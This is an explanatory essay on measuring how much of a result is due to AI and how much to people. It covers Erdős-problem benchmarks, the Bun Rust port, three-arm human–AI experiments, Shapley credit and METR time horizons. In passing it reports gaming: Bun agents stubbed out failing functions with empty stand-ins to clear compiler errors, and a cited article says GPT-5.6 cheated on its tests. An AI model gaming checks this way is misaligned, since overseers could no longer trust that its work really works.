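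A poor checker leaves people much of the work of picking out correct answers. Suppose a fraction p of the system's answers are correct, and the checker passes all of these and a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of passing answers that are correct is then p / (p + (1 − p)f). If p and f are both 0.05, only about 51 per cent of the passing answers are correct, and someone still has to sort them. If p stays at 0.05 and f is 0.001, about 98 per cent are correct.

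Even with a perfect proof checker, people have to check the formal statement and judge whether the result matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) made the second point about Astra's ten results.

### Two Erdős problems, or five

Thomas Bloom, who criticised companies for reporting only their successes, has since helped to build a benchmark that counts the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, begins its case for the benchmark with a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who said that evidence about AI and open problems usually omits the failures, the costs and the extent of human guidance. It is also often unclear how much of a solution had already been published.

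Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website of questions associated with Paul Erdős. He selected for importance and difficulty, so his choices probably didn't favour the machines. Because the list was fixed in advance, every failure counted. Lean versions of 50 already existed. Software wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, though Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the research group is still seeking more expert review.

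Each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access and no human guidance, but it could search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A program checked the proofs. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the four other models solved none.

The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets or a different harness. Across all its attempts, including the first run, it solved five:

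| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

The table shows why a single value of p is misleading. Astra succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts, or about 7 per cent. If that were its chance on every problem, it would solve a given problem six times out of six in fewer than one in a million sets of six attempts. Astra was evidently well able to solve problem 74, so selection hardly matters there. For problems 548 and 571, an announcement that mentioned only the success would leave out two failures.

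The 172 attempts come to only about three per problem, so the failures are less conclusive than they might seem. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail three times in a row about 30 per cent of the time.

The benchmark run produced two solutions for roughly $20,000. All the attempts together produced five for more than $220,000, or more than $44,000 each. Both counts are correct, but only the benchmark run's can be compared with other models' scores.

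Even this careful run undercounted Astra's costs. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the harness used the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's unsuccessful attempts therefore cost $545 or more. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a solution to problem 1, which had cost $405. But the budget shown to Astra during the run had overstated the money left, and Astra might have worked differently with the correct figure.

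Counting the human work supports the claim that Astra solved two significant problems without human help during the run. People chose the problems and prepared the statements beforehand, and they are still working out what the proofs mean. Bloom, for instance, found the argument for problem 1 more natural after restating it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points). The benchmark does not measure the ability to find good questions, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as the harder part of much mathematical research.

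Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. It keeps the official runs separate from Epoch's extra attempts and from outside solutions, many of which came from OpenAI's October release. The proofs help to show that the problems were solved, but without a full record of the attempts, an assessor can't tell how much human guidance or selection was involved.

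### Porting Bun

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust's compiler catches many memory errors of the kind that had been a recurring problem in Bun. The translation took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a year. He also discloses that he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

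The finished program seems to work. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

Sumner's account covers most entries in the audit:

- **Choosing and framing:** He decided to translate everything at once and to stay close to the old code, so that his team could still maintain it. He had done a similar translation by hand when he first wrote Bun.
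- **Background:** The old program showed in detail what the new one had to do. Sumner also spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents.
- **Hints and corrections:** He monitored the work for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. When agents interfered with one another's files, he had Claude ban the commands responsible.
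- **Selecting and verifying:** Separate agents reviewed each change, and Bun's existing test suite, with about a million checks, showed what still didn't work.

The first draft took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked. Sumner reports about 16,000 compiler errors, and agents dealt with some of them by replacing the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He responded by having reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

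That one-sentence rule applied to every agent and every file. Comparing the number of words Sumner typed with the number of lines Claude wrote would therefore badly understate his contribution.

There is good evidence that Claude wrote the code, but not that it ported Bun by itself. It is harder to tell how much the port depended on Sumner, because he doesn't give his total working hours or a full log of his messages. It also isn't clear whether he was the only person involved, since he writes "I rewrote Bun" while an Anthropic event page says his team did it.

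The obvious rerun would give the agents the old code, the tests and a one-line request. Sumner avoided that approach, so there is no result to compare with his. Another useful rerun would keep his method but put an engineer who doesn't know Bun in charge. In either case, the assessor would have to make sure the model hadn't seen the published Rust version.

### Research without an answer key

Bun's agents had an existing program to copy and tests to pass. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with neither a program to copy nor tests to pass. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data a model receives has changed in character.

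The papers' authors framed the questions without hinting at promising methods. The agents then had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to powerful processors and the web. The authors reviewed the two resulting papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

People stepped in three times, to repair a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by 24 hours, and ask for a clearer rewrite. The rewrite request contributed to the writing, but none of this helped with the research questions. Otherwise, the agents reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing environment, and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Asked beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

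The agents failed mainly at deciding what was worth doing. Their early ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers found serious faults, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

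The agents, then, get the credit for the engineering. The failures suggest that a researcher's judgement would have made a difference, but the study doesn't measure how much. Measuring that would take another run in which the same agents got, say, an hour of advice each day from one of the study's authors.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the first harness caused them, but newer models might still do better.

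### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic's scientists had asked for "interesting new examples" of such enzymes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, and one found a repeating pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing.

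Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that, according to Anthropic, people gave only the initial instructions and did the laboratory work. The agents found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look. Narrowing the candidates to 20 takes about 13 bits of information, and by Anthropic's account no person supplied any of it.

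The achievement is still uncertain. Nobody knows what the system does, and outside scientists hadn't reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledges earlier researchers had identified the enzyme. The company claims credit for recognising the pattern beside it.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group had been studying these enzymes for four years and had found the same thing more than a year before the announcement. The group hadn't published its results, but it had used Claude regularly for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre says it shared key findings with Claude. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says he is concerned that Anthropic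 used this information to train later models. Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team can't see them.

Mestre may have been first even if Claude found the pattern independently. His group's dated drafts and data could settle who was first, but they can't show whether his findings reached the model that Anthropic used. NDTV reports that there is no established evidence that they did.

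This is a question about background in the audit, and Anthropic holds the records that would answer it. The company hasn't described its exact prompts, so outsiders also can't rule out that they contained hints. An independent examiner would need the prompts, the agents' transcripts and a way to search the training data for Mestre's findings. Rerunning the search with a model that predates his group's use of Claude wouldn't help much, because a model that old might well fail for other reasons.

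An easier test would be to ask the same version of Claude, without the DNA database, what lies beside the gene. If the model could describe the repeats in detail without seeing the sequence, it had probably learned about them in training. If it couldn't, Anthropic's account would become somewhat more likely, although training material can influence a model that can't recall it on request.

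## Testing people and machines apart and together

A contribution audit covers a single result, but an employer usually wants to know more broadly whether her staff do better work with the machine, and whether the machine would do better still without them. A three-arm experiment can answer both questions. Researchers give the same tasks to people alone, the machine alone, and people working with the machine, then score all the answers in the same way.

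Suppose the tasks are 100 tax questions. A clerk working alone gets 40 right, a model working alone gets 70, and the clerk using the model gets 60. A real experiment would use many clerks and randomly choose which ones could use the model, so that the best clerks didn't all end up in one group.

Even when a model works "alone", someone has to send it the questions. Researchers can use a fixed prompt with no hints, then score the answers without commenting on them or choosing among them.

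### Augmentation and synergy

Call the person's solo score P, the machine's solo score M, and the score of both together B. Then:

- augmentation = B − P
- synergy = B − max(P, M), where max(P, M) is the higher of the two solo scores

In the tax example, augmentation is 60 − 40 = +20 and synergy is 60 − 70 = −10.

A clerk deciding whether to use the model should look at augmentation, which is whether she does better with the model than without it. She does, so she should use the model. Her employer, if he is free to arrange the work however he likes, should look at synergy, which is whether the two together do better than either alone. They don't, because he would get more right answers from the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines the two measures this way and notes that augmentation is still useful where the law, ethics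 or safety rules out full automation. An employer in that position can't use the model alone, so its solo score doesn't matter much to him.

Augmentation is a poor measure of what the person contributed. If the clerk had copied all of the model's answers, augmentation would have been +30, higher than when she used her own judgement, and synergy would have been zero.

People who praise teams of humans and machines are often claiming synergy. In *Being Analog*, the design researcher Donald Norman writes that he and his calculator are more powerful together than either is alone. His claim is hard to dispute for a calculator, because Norman chooses the problem and the method and leaves it only the arithmetic. The claim is less obvious for a model that can also choose the method.

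*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a similar idea, complementarity, by comparing the errors of the person, the machine and the team. It adds that a team may give an answer that neither member first proposed. For example, a clerk's first answer might be that an expense is fully deductible and the model's that none of it is, but together they might conclude that half of it is deductible.

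### Dividing the credit

Neither measure shows how much of the 60 is due to the clerk. We can calculate that share with the Shapley value, mentioned in the previous section as a way to handle overlapping contributions. Shapley (1967) describes this value in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

With two players, there are only two orders in which they can join. If the clerk joins first, she raises the score from 0 to 40. If she joins after the model, she changes it from 70 to 60, a loss of 10. Her share is the average of the two changes, and the model's share works the same way:

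- person's share = ½ × [P + (B − M)] = ½ × [40 + (60 − 70)] = 15
- machine's share = ½ × [M + (B − P)] = ½ × [70 + (60 − 40)] = 45

The shares add up to the joint score of 60.

Someone who accepts the inertness claim might object that the model's solo score should be 0, because nobody would have started it. The shares then become ½ × [40 + 60] = 50 for the clerk and ½ × [0 + 20] = 10 for the model. The clerk's share more than triples, although no answer has changed. Synergy also rises from −10 to +20, because the better solo score is now 40.

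Other baselines give other results:

| What "alone" means | Person | Machine | Both | Synergy | Person's share | Machine's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each receives the questions and a start | 40 | 70 | 60 | −10 | 15 | 45 |
| Nobody starts the machine | 40 | 0 | 60 | +20 | 50 | 10 |
| Nobody gives either of them the questions | 0 | 0 | 60 | +60 | 30 | 30 |
| The person alone may use a search engine | 50 | 70 | 60 | −10 | 20 | 40 |

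Scoring the model at 0 gives the clerk credit for a start command, which a timer could have supplied. It is also inconsistent, because the clerk wouldn't have answered any tax questions either if nobody had handed them to her. Applying the same rule to both produces the even split in the third row, but that split doesn't show which is better at tax. To find out how much of the intellectual work each can do, an assessor should use the first row, where both get what they need to begin.

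Researchers who use Shapley values to explain a model's predictions have a similar problem. To measure how much a patient's height contributed to a prediction, for example, they have to choose a baseline to put in its place when height is "absent". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) says that this choice is somewhat arbitrary but heavily influences the result, and that a neutral baseline may not exist. Researchers often justify the Shapley value as the only method that satisfies certain axioms of fairness. Sundararajan and Najmi reply in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (2019) that the calculation can be set up in many ways, which give very different results, so the uniqueness proof doesn't single out one answer.

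The right baseline can also differ between team members. For teams of AI agents, *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) suggests replacing an absent specialist with a weaker model of the same kind, so that the specialist gets credit only for what it adds to basic skill. An employer could likewise compare the clerk with a trainee instead of with an unfilled post.

### Freestyle chess

Chess players were teaming up with computers long before language models existed. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a version of the game in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any mixture of people and programs. Grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary ones. In his essay *The Chess Master and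 the Computer* (2010), Kasparov gave the credit to their skill in directing the programs. He concluded that weak players who used their computers well could beat both a strong computer playing alone and strong players who used their computers less well.

The tournament is much weaker evidence than a three-arm experiment, because the teams used different equipment and nobody entered the amateurs' three computers without the amateurs. Still, the result is good reason to think that people could help chess programs play better in 2005.

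People probably no longer add much to the play of chess programs. Programs are now far stronger than any person, and someone who overrules one is much more likely to be wrong than right. The closest thing to a continuing test of human help is correspondence chess, in which players may generally use programs. Most top-level games end in draws, which suggests that human help seldom turns a draw into a win, but also makes small advantages hard to measure. A player may still help by deciding which positions the program should study for longer.

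### What hundreds of experiments found

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured people alone, the machine alone and both together. Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted each difference between two average scores to Hedges' g, which is roughly that difference divided by the standard deviation.

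On average, people working with the machine did considerably better than people alone (augmentation of 0.64), but somewhat worse than whichever of the two, person or machine, did better alone (synergy of −0.23).

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, with almost entirely different studies:

| | 2024 meta-analysis | *AutoAnalysis*, October 2026 |
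|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier study that used the same set-up and equally accurate AI for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds:

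| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

The same pattern appeared across the 2024 data. Average synergy was +0.46 when people were better than the machine and −0.54 when the machine was better. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine.

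The hotel reviews also show how much the baseline matters. With a baseline of 0, the Shapley shares are 25.5 points for the people and 43.5 for the AI. But if half the reviews were fake, guessing would get 50 per cent right, so only the 19 points above that should be divided. The people's share would then be 0.5 points and the AI's 18.5.

Average synergy may be a slightly harsh measure. Researchers compare the team with whichever solo performer did better, and when the two are close, the winner may have been lucky. The 2024 meta-analysis also left out tasks that a person or a machine can't do alone but can do with the other's help, and synergy should be greatest on these tasks. But researchers probably prefer to publish successes, and this publication bias would tend to make synergy look better than it is.

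The 2026 figures need more caution because AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. A separate agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions, made after a full reading, about which papers to include. It found no errors in a sample of the extracted numbers, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that different models can make the same mistakes. Excluding outlying experiments reduced the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. Smaller experiments also tended to report more augmentation, which may mean the average is too high.

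The synergy result is based on only 54 experiments, because most of the 451 that measured augmentation did not test the AI alone. Without that test, a researcher can show that a tool helps people, but not whether the tool would do better without them.

*AutoAnalysis* also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which usually appear well after the experiment, so it probably contains few results for models released in 2026. These models perform better alone than earlier ones. If the earlier pattern holds, people will find it harder to add anything to the models' work on tasks with a clear right answer, but this is still a prediction.

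Some teams outperform both of their members. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment on deciding how much stock to order. An optimisation algorithm advised the decision-maker in every arm, so "human-only" in the paper means a person with the algorithm, which is a sensible baseline for a firm that already has one. People with the algorithm, or a language model with the algorithm, averaged 0.484 at best. When the language model also advised the person, the average was 0.534, about 10 per cent higher. The difference is very unlikely to be due to which people took part, but the experiment used only three stock-ordering problems, so the result might not hold for others.

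### Medical cases

Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens when ordinary people use a capable model. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), they gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

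Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3 per cent. For people using the same models, the figures were below 34.5 per cent and below 44.2 per cent respectively. These people did no better than the control group on either measure, and a great deal of the models' knowledge was lost when people used them.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because a model working alone received the whole scenario, written out clearly, while a model working with a participant received only what the participant typed. The solo result is therefore a poor predictor of how well a chatbot will help a patient, who doesn't have a doctor's summary to paste in. But it is good evidence that the models could handle the cases when they had the facts.

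Doctors, like members of the public, can do worse with a model than the model does alone, even though they know which facts matter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for doctors without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. However, these doctors were using a model that is now old.

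### Novices in a laboratory

A patient can act on a model's answer by making a phone call, but someone in a laboratory also has to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models help beginners with such work. The researchers wanted to know whether models could help an untrained person acquire dangerous skills, so they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience tasks that together represent part of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

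The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet with language models and 76 to use it without them. Four people in the first group (5.2 per cent) and five in the second (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks.

So few successes can't rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results favour the models slightly:

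- On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, which falls just short of conventional significance.
- People with models got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they didn't finish.
- An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers devised after the trial, estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times to 2.62 times.

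On this evidence, the models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little and almost certainly didn't turn them into competent virologists. Newer models may help more, and so may practice using them. No published laboratory trial yet seems to have tested novices with models released in 2026.

This trial had no machine-only arm because a language model can't handle a pipette. The trial can therefore measure augmentation but not synergy. If an assessor scored the model alone as 0, that score would reflect the model's inability to do physical lab work rather than a lack of knowledge about biology.

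### How people lose a machine's advantage

People can lose the benefit of a good model by giving it poor input. In the Oxford trial, participants often left out symptoms that the model needed. Some of the laboratory novices may also have asked poor questions, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture. However, how much people used the models did not predict success in growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

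People also ignore good answers. In the Oxford trial, the models mentioned a relevant condition in well over half of the conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. The models had usually mentioned wrong conditions too, and participants had to choose among the conditions without medical knowledge.

Over-reliance, the opposite mistake, doesn't lower the team's score below the model's. A clerk who accepts everything the model tells her loses the chance to correct it, but she still scores 70, the same as the model. If a team does worse than its machine, either the machine got worse information than it had alone, or people rejected some of its correct answers.

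Some arithmetic shows how good the clerk's judgement would have to be. Assume that her mistakes and the model's are independent, and that she always keeps an answer they agree on. Out of 100 questions:

| Who is right at first | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 28 |
| Only the model | 42 |
| Only the clerk | 12 |
| Neither | 18 |

In 54 cases, exactly one of them is right, and the joint score depends on whose answer she picks. They would score 82 if she always picked correctly, and 55 on average if she tossed a coin. Their actual score of 60 means that she picked correctly in 32 of the 54 cases, or 59 per cent, which is slightly better than chance. To beat the model, she would have to pick correctly in more than 42 of them, or 78 per cent, which would be hard for someone who gets 40 per cent of the questions right by herself.

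This also explains why a better machine can be harder to work with. As the model improves, it is right in a larger share of its disagreements with the clerk, so the clerk has to be more selective about overruling it. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others in which making the AI as accurate as possible sometimes made the team less effective, because people found it harder to predict when a more complex model would be wrong.

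Some machine errors are hard for any novice to catch. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without models, but they weren't noticeably more likely to request the right ones.

One remedy is to divide the job, so that the person doesn't have to judge the machine's answer to every question. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to draw conclusions from. *AutoAnalysis* found that studies with some division of labour reported more augmentation and synergy. But those studies may have differed in other ways, and the researchers didn't correct for having tested many such factors, so the finding is worth testing in an experiment but isn't yet established.

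Performance also depends on how people use the model. Kulveit and colleagues describe Chen and Chan's study of creative work, in which non-experts who wrote their own text and asked a language model for comments came closer to expert quality. Experts who let the model write the text did worse, apparently because they stayed too close to the model's first ideas.

### The case for testing teams

If solo scores predict joint performance so badly, researchers should test more teams. This is the proposal in Kulveit and colleagues' position paper, and the trials above are good evidence for it. They suggest three tiers of evaluation:

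1. Standalone benchmarks, to screen for basic ability.
2. Tests with simulated users, to try out different ways of working together.
3. Tests with real people, for systems that are close to release or for a first measurement in a new field.

They would measure the quality of the finished work and how easily the pair recovers from a misunderstanding. They would also measure whether people learn from the machine, trust it when they should, and still feel in control.

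The obvious objection to trials with people is that they are slow and expensive. A laboratory can run a benchmark overnight, but a trial requires ethical approval, recruitment and payment, and the model may be out of date before the trial ends. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the benefits justify the expense, that researchers could share platforms and pools of participants, and that most versions of a model would never need the full test. They point to the existing market for recruiting patients to clinical trials.

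Their other answer, the weakest part of the proposal, is to use AI models that imitate users. They acknowledge that simulated users probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness, emotions and variety, and they would use them only for early screening. In the Oxford trial, Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, and the results didn't predict how real participants would fail. A test with simulated users that describe their symptoms fully and recognise the right answer will miss the problems it is meant to find.

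People also vary much more than benchmarks do, so a trial of the same model may give very different results with experienced users than with beginners. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how skilled participants are at working with AI, giving each person tasks both with and without it, and describing the participants clearly. These steps would help but would add to the cost.

They argue that tests of whether AI could help someone build a weapon are really tests of a human-AI team, and that looking at the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. They are right that such tests need people, but the laboratory trial suggests that for novices, looking at the AI alone can overestimate the risk, since models that beat experts on biology benchmarks gave beginners only modest help. An expert might get much more help from the same models, so one team's result shouldn't be applied to every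 team.

Kulveit and colleagues propose starting with software. Participants would fix real faults in publicly available programs under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person working with an AI in real time, and a person handing work to an AI and returning later. Researchers would count the faults fixed, check the quality of the code, and record when people accepted or overruled the AI's suggestions. They would also test participants without AI before and after the session.

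This design needs both solo arms. If a new model raises the joint score from 60 to 65, nobody can tell without a solo test whether the model has become better at explaining its answers to the clerk or has learned more about tax. So although Kulveit and colleagues want the field to focus more on teams, their own experiment depends on being able to assess the machine apart from its users.

### Amplifying a person's thinking or replacing it

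A single session can't show whether, after a year of using the model, the clerk will have learned from it or forgotten how to answer the questions herself. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose measures to tell these outcomes apart. They call it amplification when the pair does better than either alone and the person's own ability doesn't decline, and delegation when the person increasingly hands over the reasoning.

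Their main measures, in the notation used here, are:

- Cognitive Amplification Index = (B − max(P, M)) / max(P, M), which is synergy as a fraction of the better solo score.
- Dependency Ratio = M / B, the machine's solo score divided by the joint score.
- Human Cognitive Drift Rate = the change in P between two tests without AI, divided by the time between them.

A further measure, the Human Reliance Index, is just 1 minus the Dependency Ratio.

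In their example, an engineer diagnosing faults is right 70 per cent of the time, an AI 80 per cent, and the two together 92 per cent. The amplification index is (0.92 − 0.80) / 0.80 = 0.15, so there is synergy. The dependency ratio is 0.80 / 0.92 = 0.87, which they classify as AI-dominated. For the tax clerk, the index is −0.14 and the ratio is 1.17.

The dependency ratio is a misleading measure of who did the work because it ignores the person's solo score. It would be 0.87 whether the engineer alone was right 70 per cent of the time or 10 per cent. The Shapley shares in this example are 0.41 for the engineer and 0.51 for the AI, which doesn't look like domination. When the AI scores higher alone than the person does, the ratio can be calculated from the amplification index, so it adds no information. If the AI alone is right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio can't fall below 0.9 even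 if the team is always right, so the pair will always count as AI-dominated.

The drift rate adds information that a three-arm experiment on one day can't provide. So far, though, Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a computer simulation of 1,000 workers, whose skills grew when they worked alone and could decline when they relied on AI. The researchers chose these rules themselves and say that the simulation doesn't estimate how quickly real people lose skills.

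The simulation's results mostly follow from how the researchers built it. In the first version, a worker who used AI performed at roughly the AI's own level, whatever the worker knew. None of 2,640 combinations of settings produced synergy, because the workers had no way to improve on the AI's answer. The researchers then added a term that rewarded combining human skill with the AI, and 556 of 1,215 runs produced synergy. They draw the design lesson that a person's knowledge must have some way to affect the result. The lesson is sensible, but the simulation assumes it and so can't be evidence for it.

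Even in the simulation, the drift rate differed little between ways of working. In one set of runs, it averaged −0.0004 for workers who always used AI and +0.0001 for those who used it half the time. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, because the standard deviation between runs was nearly 0.004.

With real people, a drift rate also needs a comparison group. If a trainee's unaided score rises by 5 points over six months of using a model, but trainees who learned without the model gained 12 points in the same time, the model may have held her back even though her drift rate is positive.

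## Measuring how long a system works without help

A three-arm experiment can measure how well a machine answers tax questions on its own, but each question takes only a few minutes. An employer who wants to leave an agent running overnight also needs to know how big a job it can finish without help. Each human input between setting the task and accepting the result is an intervention, and an agent that needs fewer interventions is more autonomous.

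Running for a long time without help is neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence. A thermostat can keep a house at 20 degrees for ten winters without anyone touching it, because the job never changes and only requires comparing two temperatures. A tax adviser may speak only when a client asks her something and settle a hard question in two minutes, so she would rank far below the thermostat on hours of unprompted work.

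The adviser might be able to run a long project if she wanted to, but her answers would be just as good if she never wanted anything, like the boffin Hayes imagined. A long run is better evidence of intelligence when the work is hard, because the system then has to follow a plan, notice its own mistakes and recover from them. An assessor therefore has to know how hard the work was as well as how long the system did it alone.

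### Scales of autonomy

Long before language models existed, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten ways of sharing work between a person and a computer, in a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1, the person does the whole job. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, it tells the person what it will do in time for them to stop it. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell the person.

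In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang published a scale that classifies AI agents by the user's role. When an agent arranges a business trip, an operator tells it which flights to look up, a collaborator does some of the searching herself, and a consultant answers when it asks whether she minds an early start. An approver only confirms the payment, and an observer watches and can stop the agent.

Scales like these describe who does what, but they don't measure ability. The traveller can move her agent to the top level just by leaving it unsupervised, and it may then book a hotel in the wrong city.

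*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2024) rates a system's performance, from "emerging" to "superhuman", separately from its autonomy, from tool to agent. A chess program plays at a superhuman level even when a commentator uses it as a tool to check one position. The paper treats autonomy as a choice people make when they deploy a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly argues that autonomy depends on the user's supervision and the product's design as well as on the model.

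*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, describes a way to assess an agent's autonomy without running it. An inspector reads the orchestration code, the part of the harness that coordinates the agent's work, and scores it for how much impact the agent can have and how much oversight people keep. The inspector might find, for example, that the agent can spend money only after someone clicks "approve". This method is cheap and safe, and it shows where a person can step in, but not how often she would need to.

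### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, the organisation whose staff helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, measures autonomy by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. METR calculates it as follows:

1. Researchers collect tasks with a clear test of success. The suite METR used in June 2026 had more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.
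2. Skilled people do the tasks, and the researchers use their times as the lengths of the tasks.
3. An agent attempts the same tasks without help, and the researchers record each success and failure.
4. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results, with the chance of success on one axis and the logarithm of task length on the other. On a logarithmic scale, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two, because both are doublings.
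5. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, and often the length at which it crosses 80 per cent.

If H is the 50% horizon, t is the length of a task and b is the slope of the curve, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H/t))).

Suppose H is 320 minutes and b is 0.6 per doubling. The curve then gives these chances:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
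| 20 minutes | 92% |
| 80 minutes | 77% |
| 160 minutes | 65% |
| 320 minutes | 50% |
| 640 minutes | 35% |
| 1,280 minutes | 23% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and 1.39 / 0.6 is about 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings below 320 minutes, or about 65 minutes. An employer who can accept at most one failure in five would therefore plan around jobs of about an hour, not the headline figure of more than five hours. For 99% reliability, the same curve gives about a minute and a half, although METR's tasks provide little evidence about performance at that extreme.

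Another model with the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1 would be much more useful to her, because its 80% horizon would be about two hours.

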